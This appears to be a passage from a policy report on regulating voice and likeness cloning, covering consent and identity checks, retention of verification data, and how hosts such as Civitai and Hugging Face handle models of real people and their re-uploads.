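OpenAI lets only eligible customers clone voices from recordings, and they must apply through its sales team and provide a recording of the speaker's consent. Any customer of its programming interface can create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch, but OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person. Treating cloned and described voices differently is sensible because an invented voice has no owner to consent, though a user could try to describe a real person's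 voice without naming them.

A verification duty should include a right to a reason and an appeal, because unexplained refusals are a known problem with verification systems. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI refused access after a contractor had confirmed their licence, gave no reason and allowed no second attempt. One complaint doesn't show how common such refusals are, but they would matter more if the law required every competing service to run the same check.

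### Who would bear the cost

A strict identity rule would most harm people without identity documents. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company can't make exceptions to its process. A tiered duty would spare most people without documents, because someone who clones only their own voice would need a consent check and a payment card, not a passport. A service could accept a bank transfer or a verified phone contract instead of a card.

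Some satirists' safety may depend on staying anonymous. An exception for satire would let them clone people without consent, which makes some other check more important. An independent verifier could confirm that a customer is a real person whom the service hasn't banned, without giving the service the customer's name. The verifier would disclose the name only under a court order. The European Union's digital identity wallets, which member states are due to offer around the end of 2026, are meant to let people prove single facts about themselves in a similar way. An independent verifier would still not reassure satirists who fear their own country's courts.

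A person with a failing voice may not pass the consent check even when present. OpenAI rejects a consent recording that doesn't match the script exactly, and speech recognition often makes more mistakes with slurred speech, a stammer or a Deaf speaker's accent. Illness can also change a voice enough that it no longer matches old recordings. A speech therapist or clinic could vouch for the patient, as universities would vouch for scientists under the proposal for protein-design tools. Where there is no clinic, a relative could vouch instead, and staff could review the case. Reviewing a customer by hand cost about $14 in the DNA study, which is affordable if only a few people need it.

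Small firms would also pay more per customer than large ones, because they spread the cost of building a check over fewer sales. The consent check needs speech recognition and speaker matching, and free versions of both exist. Identity checks are harder to build well, so most small firms would buy them from a contractor. A law could reduce the cost by exempting services that offer only invented voices. It should not exempt small cloning services altogether, because scammers would then use those services.

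Collecting identity documents creates a new risk, because they can be stolen or leaked. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had broken into a customer support contractor and might have obtained photographs of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. In July 2025 Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men, exposed about 72,000 images, including roughly 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that users had submitted for verification.

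Voice data is also sensitive because people can't replace a voice the way they can replace a bank card. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing people who helped design speech software worried about how companies would save, access and use cloned voices. xAI doesn't offer custom voices in Illinois. It gives no reason, but the state's strict law on biometric data may be why.

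Using a specialist verifier keeps identity documents off the cloning company's systems. For example, Persona holds the images for Anthropic, which can look at them for an appeal but doesn't copy them, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. Fewer companies hold documents under this arrangement, but those that do become larger targets for attackers. The Government Accountability Office has warned about this concentration of identity data among vendors, according to ID Tech.

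Short retention reduces the damage from a leak at either kind of company. PatientDesk deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training a professional clone and never stores voiceprints. AssemblyAI, another speech company, deletes a clone and its source recording after 60 days unless the customer renews them, according to its *Biometric Notice and Consent FAQs*. Investigators want longer retention because they can't use deleted records.

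Different records could have different time limits. A service can delete the document image once it has verified the customer and keep only the name, the result and the date. It needs the consent recording for as long as the clone exists, and for some time afterwards in case of a dispute. The submitted scripts reveal the most about honest customers, so a limit of a few months would be reasonable. That would have been long enough for the fake Biden calls, where the phone companies took 17 days to identify the client, but it may be too short when victims discover a fraud much later.

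A time limit on keeping verification data protects people only if the company obeys it. Tea promised in its privacy policy to delete verification photographs as soon as it had checked them, but it kept some of them. A regulator would therefore have to inspect what services delete as well as what they collect.

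## What could be asked of sites that host open cloning models?

Consent checks at cloning services would not affect anyone who downloads an open model and runs it at home. The sites that distribute these models could do some checking, because there are few such sites and they receive each model before the public does. How much they can learn depends on whether a model can copy anybody or only one person.

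### General models and single-person models

A general cloning model such as Qwen3-TTS can copy any voice, so a dubbing studio and a scammer download the same file. The user supplies the voice sample on their own computer after the download, so the host never finds out whose voice is copied.

A single-person model reproduces one individual. To make one for images, someone usually takes a general image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux and, without changing it, trains a small add-on file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) on photographs of the person. Anyone who loads both files can type a description and get new pictures of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making an add-on can take as little as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

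Other models each clone one person's voice. Retrieval-based voice conversion (RVC) is open software that turns one person's speech into another's, fast enough to use during a call. It uses a separate model for each target voice. *Real-time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion* (2023) used ready-made models of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Taylor Swift from Hugging Face.

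A host can screen models of a single person much more easily than general ones. The uploader normally names the person in the title and adds tags and sample pictures so that other users can find the model. The host can then ask whether that person agreed. A general model has no particular person whose consent the host could ask about, and refusing to host it would take it away from lawful users.

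### How many single-person models there are

Hawkins and his colleagues collected the public records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. They counted 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads since the site's launch in November 2022. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted individual women. In a second, more detailed study, they read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding models with few downloads. About 2,080 reproduced an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women.

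These figures measure the supply of models, not how often people abuse them. One person may download a model and never use it, while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The researchers chose not to generate any images, so they inferred each model's purpose from its labels. Only 46 of the celebrity models carried the tag "nsfw" (not safe for work), but 4,998 carried "sexy". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people at the time, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags.

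Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using Civitai's own marker for models of real people, which appeared on 33,804 add-on models, about 15% of those on the site. They used three language models to identify 8,243 different people. This method recognises only people with a public record, so it would miss a classmate or a former partner. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models they wanted, and the technology news site 404 Media found at least one request for a private person with no significant online presence (*Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*).

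Two counts came after Civitai banned such models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced deleted Civitai models to Hugging Face. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts for image models whose makers advertised a use that hosts prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 935 reproduced real people.

| Source | Site and date | Models of real people | How they found them |
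|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai, December 2024 | 34,439 | Uploaders' "Celebrity" tag |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai, January 2025 | 33,804 | Civitai's own marker |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Hugging Face, December 2024 | 197 | Reading names and descriptions |
| 404 Media | Hugging Face, 2025 | Over 5,000 | Tracing models deleted by Civitai |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight hosts, May 2026 | 935 | Keyword search, then AI classification |

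The 935 isn't a reliable count of what was left after the ban, because Wang and colleagues searched for words drawn from the hosts' rules, which may miss a model whose title contains only a name. The two Hugging Face figures also come from different methods. 404 Media traced models that archivists had given names such as "Test model", so reading names would not have found them.

Figures for voice models are older and rougher. Jammable, a website for making songs in famous voices, offered about 3,000 voice models, according to Fortune (2024). AI Hub, a Discord group, had more than 500,000 members, some of whom shared voice models of singers such as Rihanna and Stevie Wonder. It closed suddenly in October 2023 after complaints from the music industry, according to TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints*. Neither figure measures how many voice models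 are available now, so the evidence on hosts is mostly about images.

### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai used to accept models of real people if the pictures advertising them were not sexual, but that rule did not limit what users made after downloading a model. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site stopped creators from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

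On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images based on real people, including innocuous ones and those of people who aren't famous. The ban also covered fan art of film characters, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Civitai told users it had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act. But that Act covers sexual images, not the models that make them, so the need for a payment company was probably decisive. LA Weekly reported that the firm handling Civitai's card payments stopped doing so on 23 May.

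Civitai regained ordinary card payments that October, when it launched a version of its site that uses Stripe. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), it credited this to its stricter moderation, which by then included software to detect celebrities. In May it had said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent, which might let it bring back models of people who had consented. The safeguards it listed in November did not include a consent check.

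Within weeks, payment companies prompted Civitai to ban models of real people, which its own rules had not achieved. But the ban was broader than any law required, and it excluded people who had consented to a model of themselves. Banks create the same problem when they close the accounts of a whole category of customers.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it deleted them. Users had already begun organising an archive on Discord, and some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that over 5,000 were available on Hugging Face, or roughly one in ten. The share that survived somewhere must be higher, because people also kept private copies and used other sites. 404 Media (2025) reported that many Civitai users moved their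 models to Tensor.Art, until that site also restricted celebrity models in July under pressure from payment processors.

The archivists also ran a separate website where users could look up a deleted model and find its copies. Some of the models stayed up on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

By early 2026, archived models were in regular use. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request fake sexual images. Users had shared links to 1,451 explicit add-on models, 864 of them trained on a particular person. Of the links, 98.7% led to a single archive site. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. Of the 8,318 archived models that Wang and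 colleagues sampled, the original host had banned only 997 (12%). The forum figure is higher, probably because forum users most need an archive for models they can't get elsewhere. Neither figure measures the share of deleted models that survived.

It is less clear whether the ban increased activity elsewhere. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers call "possible displacement". Their data begin after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with levels before it.

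Their study also contains signs that the ban made abuse harder. In July one user complained that people now had to make private models of celebrities and that models of two women were impossible to find. Guides on the board linked to 156 add-on models of 141 female celebrities, far fewer than Civitai had once offered. The researchers found responses to only 62 of 17,702 image requests, although their software probably missed some. So when an easy source closes, people who can't make a fake themselves may not get one.

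These studies count files, links and comments, not people. The files clearly moved, but how many of Civitai's users moved with them remains unknown.

### Fakes that need no special model

Removing models trained on a single person now brings less benefit, because newer tools don't need them. Cui and colleagues describe image and video models that can make a sexual fake from one photograph, with no training on the target. They collected 24,105 such fakes over 41 days and estimated that 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. This figure is approximate because their classifier agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images. Earlier studies had found far fewer private targets, but one of the main sites they examined accepted only celebrities.

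Single-person models still matter for celebrities. Add-on models of celebrities often build on SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion that produced 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people. A rule against single-person models would therefore help celebrities more than, for example, a schoolgirl whose classmate has one photograph of her.

In 2023, a person who wanted to imitate Biden could look for a model trained on his voice. Now a general model such as Qwen3-TTS can imitate him from a short clip of a speech. Hosting sites could screen for named voices, as cloning services do with their blocked lists. That could still stop people who want a ready-made model of a politician's or singer's voice, but it would not protect the relatives whom scammers imitate.

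### Checks before a model goes online

**Verified uploaders.** A host could require identification from anyone who uploads a model of a real person. On Civitai, 2,804 users had uploaded the celebrity models in 2024, and one of them had uploaded 975. If the host knew that user's identity, a ban would be harder to evade with a new email address. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived model files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts. Similar concentration made controls on bulk chemicals more effective than controls on shoppers. But an uploader can still use a straw customer or move to a site without checks, and verification would not affect copies already in circulation.

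Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before publishing a model that depicts someone. A host could adapt the check that cloning services use by having the person depicted record a statement, then running the model and comparing its output with the recording or a live image. The comparison would catch an uploader who got a friend to record consent for a model of somebody else.

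The main weakness is that uploaders may not admit that a model depicts a real person. Software that detects celebrities could expose some false declarations, but private people are not on any list it could check. Keyword searches are a poor substitute. *Video Deepfake Abuse* matched over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but its search terms included words as ordinary as "realistic" and "girl". Wang and colleagues also found 66 models whose makers had disguised sensitive words in the title with symbols or numbers.

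Checking consent could be a lot of work. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, in which Civitai trained 868,069 add-on models a month for its users. If 1% of them reproduced real people, Civitai would have to make about 8,700 consent checks a month. But when Civitai trains a model itself, it has the photographs and could ask for consent before training begins.

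**Gated downloads.** Hugging Face already lets developers require users to give contact details or wait for approval before downloading a model. A gate could discourage casual misuse and give the developer a list of users. It fails once an approved user shares a copy. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating on 4chan.

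A gate would also have to cover nearly every good open voice model, because ZONOS3-Mini is not the only one that rivals commercial systems. Resemble AI, which asks for a live recording on its hosted service, released a free cloning model called Chatterbox in 2025. In a test Resemble published, listeners preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs about 64% of the time. Chatterbox watermarks its audio, but users have the code and can remove that step.

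Some developers have chosen not to release voice models. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had no plans to release its VALL-E 2 voice cloner because of the risk of impersonation. In August 2025 it released another speech model, VibeVoice, but withdrew the code within weeks after finding that people had used it in unintended ways. By then others had made copies, as the licence allowed, and they continued to distribute them. Withdrawing a released model therefore mostly hinders people who don't know where to find a copy, while withholding it from the start keeps it out of reach until somebody builds an equivalent.

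### Removal, matching and records

**Removal on notice.** A host could be required to remove a model of a single person when that person complains, as the NO FAKES bill would require platforms to do with unauthorised replicas. This works best for people who have organisations to act for them. Jammable removed its models of Amy Winehouse and Drake after the BPI, which represents British record companies, threatened to sue. A collection of voice models by AnimeSessions came down after many removal requests, and AnimeSessions then published a new version without voices associated with the American actors' union or record industry.

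Before complaining, a private person would have to find the model, which is nearly impossible when the file is called "Test model" and the person it depicts is identified only on a separate website. The host's rules can also be open to dispute. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's policy as forbidding content published without the consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people. A law that explicitly covered models of real people would settle the matter and let hosts act without waiting for a complaint.

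**Matching of re-uploads.** Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of models they have removed. Identical files always produce the same fingerprint. Civitai has a fingerprint for every model, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' fingerprints. Hugging Face could have compared that list with its own files to find exact copies, even renamed ones.

Fingerprint matching is especially useful against bulk archiving. Wang and colleagues found two collections on Hugging Face that contained the same 9,982 files. Much of the archive site's content is also links to files on Hugging Face, so one large host could break many of those links at once by removing the files. However, changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint. To catch altered copies, a host would have to compare the numbers inside the models or the pictures they generate, which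 takes more computing. Hosts also can't use matching to catch copies on private disks or in torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers.

For every model it removes, a host could keep the uploader's details, the evidence of consent and the model's fingerprint. This would help police find the uploader and help the host recognise the same file later. Download records would be much less useful, because they can't show what people do with a model on their own computers. Most would concern lawful users, and storing those users' names for years would create the same risk of a leak as storing identity documents.

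### Objections from open-source developers and researchers

Many open-source contributors work under pseudonyms, and some would stop contributing rather than send a host their passport. This is a good reason not to check everyone who uploads code or a general model. It is a weaker objection to checking people who publish a model of someone else, since the upload already shows the cloned person's name and face.

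Researchers also need access to cloning tools. The 2023 study that took models of Biden's and Swift's voices from Hugging Face used them to build a detector of fake speech. Detectors work less well on cloning systems they weren't trained on, so restricting access could make fake speech harder to detect. Most of this work would still be possible if general models stayed open, and researchers can train them on volunteers' voices. Studies of politicians' voices would need an exception, perhaps with a university vouching for the researcher.

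Hosts would need an exception for satire, as cloning services would, but they would have less evidence for judging it because they see only the model file, not how people use it. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and a model like that can make a cartoonish joke or a fake declaration of war. Civitai avoided having to judge what counts as satire by banning everyone's likeness.

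Developers also argue that restrictions achieve little once copies exist, which is largely true of the most popular old models. But people keep making new models. Civitai users added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone. Refusing such a model at first upload stops copying from that site, although its maker can still share it privately. Cui and colleagues similarly conclude that hosts should concentrate on preventing publication instead of deleting models afterwards.

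As with cloning services, the rules should cover small hosts too, or uploaders would move to them. A foreign or anonymous site could ignore the law, so other companies become important in those cases.

### Payment firms, search engines, app stores and rented computing

Payment companies have the most visible influence, and they prompted changes at Civitai and Tensor.Art within months of each other. They have much less power over sites that don't need their services, such as a free archive or an anonymous forum. A payment company that fears bad publicity also has little reason to protect lawful models. A law that defined which models require consent could make these companies' decisions more predictable.

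Search engines can make a site harder to find without removing it. Google announced in 2024 that it would lower the ranking of sites from which it had removed many fake sexual images. The same approach could work against websites that index disguised models, because the files are hard to find without the index. It would do less about links that people share on forums and in private chats.

App stores can act against services that package a model for people without technical skill. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures, in the Apple and Google stores. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualised deepfakes. Before approving an app, a store can also ask the developer how the app verifies consent. But users can reach many of these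 services through a browser or the messaging app Telegram, where the stores' rules do not apply.

Companies that rent out computing can see more of the misuse. OctoML, which generated images for Civitai on rented Amazon servers, stopped working with Civitai in December 2023 after 404 Media reported that some of the images might amount to child sexual abuse material. In 2022 Google barred users of Colab, its service for running code on Google's machines, from making deepfakes. Model developers can also restrict misuse through their licences. After Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from July 2025, Civitai removed the company's main models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

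The clearest gap is in services that run other people's models for a fee. Wang and colleagues matched 3,928 of the models in their study to one provider, Runware, whose customers can use them without downloading anything. A company that generates pictures from a model of one person has the customer's account, a payment record and a copy of every request, so it should have the same consent duty as any other cloning service. That duty would not cover people who run the model at home.
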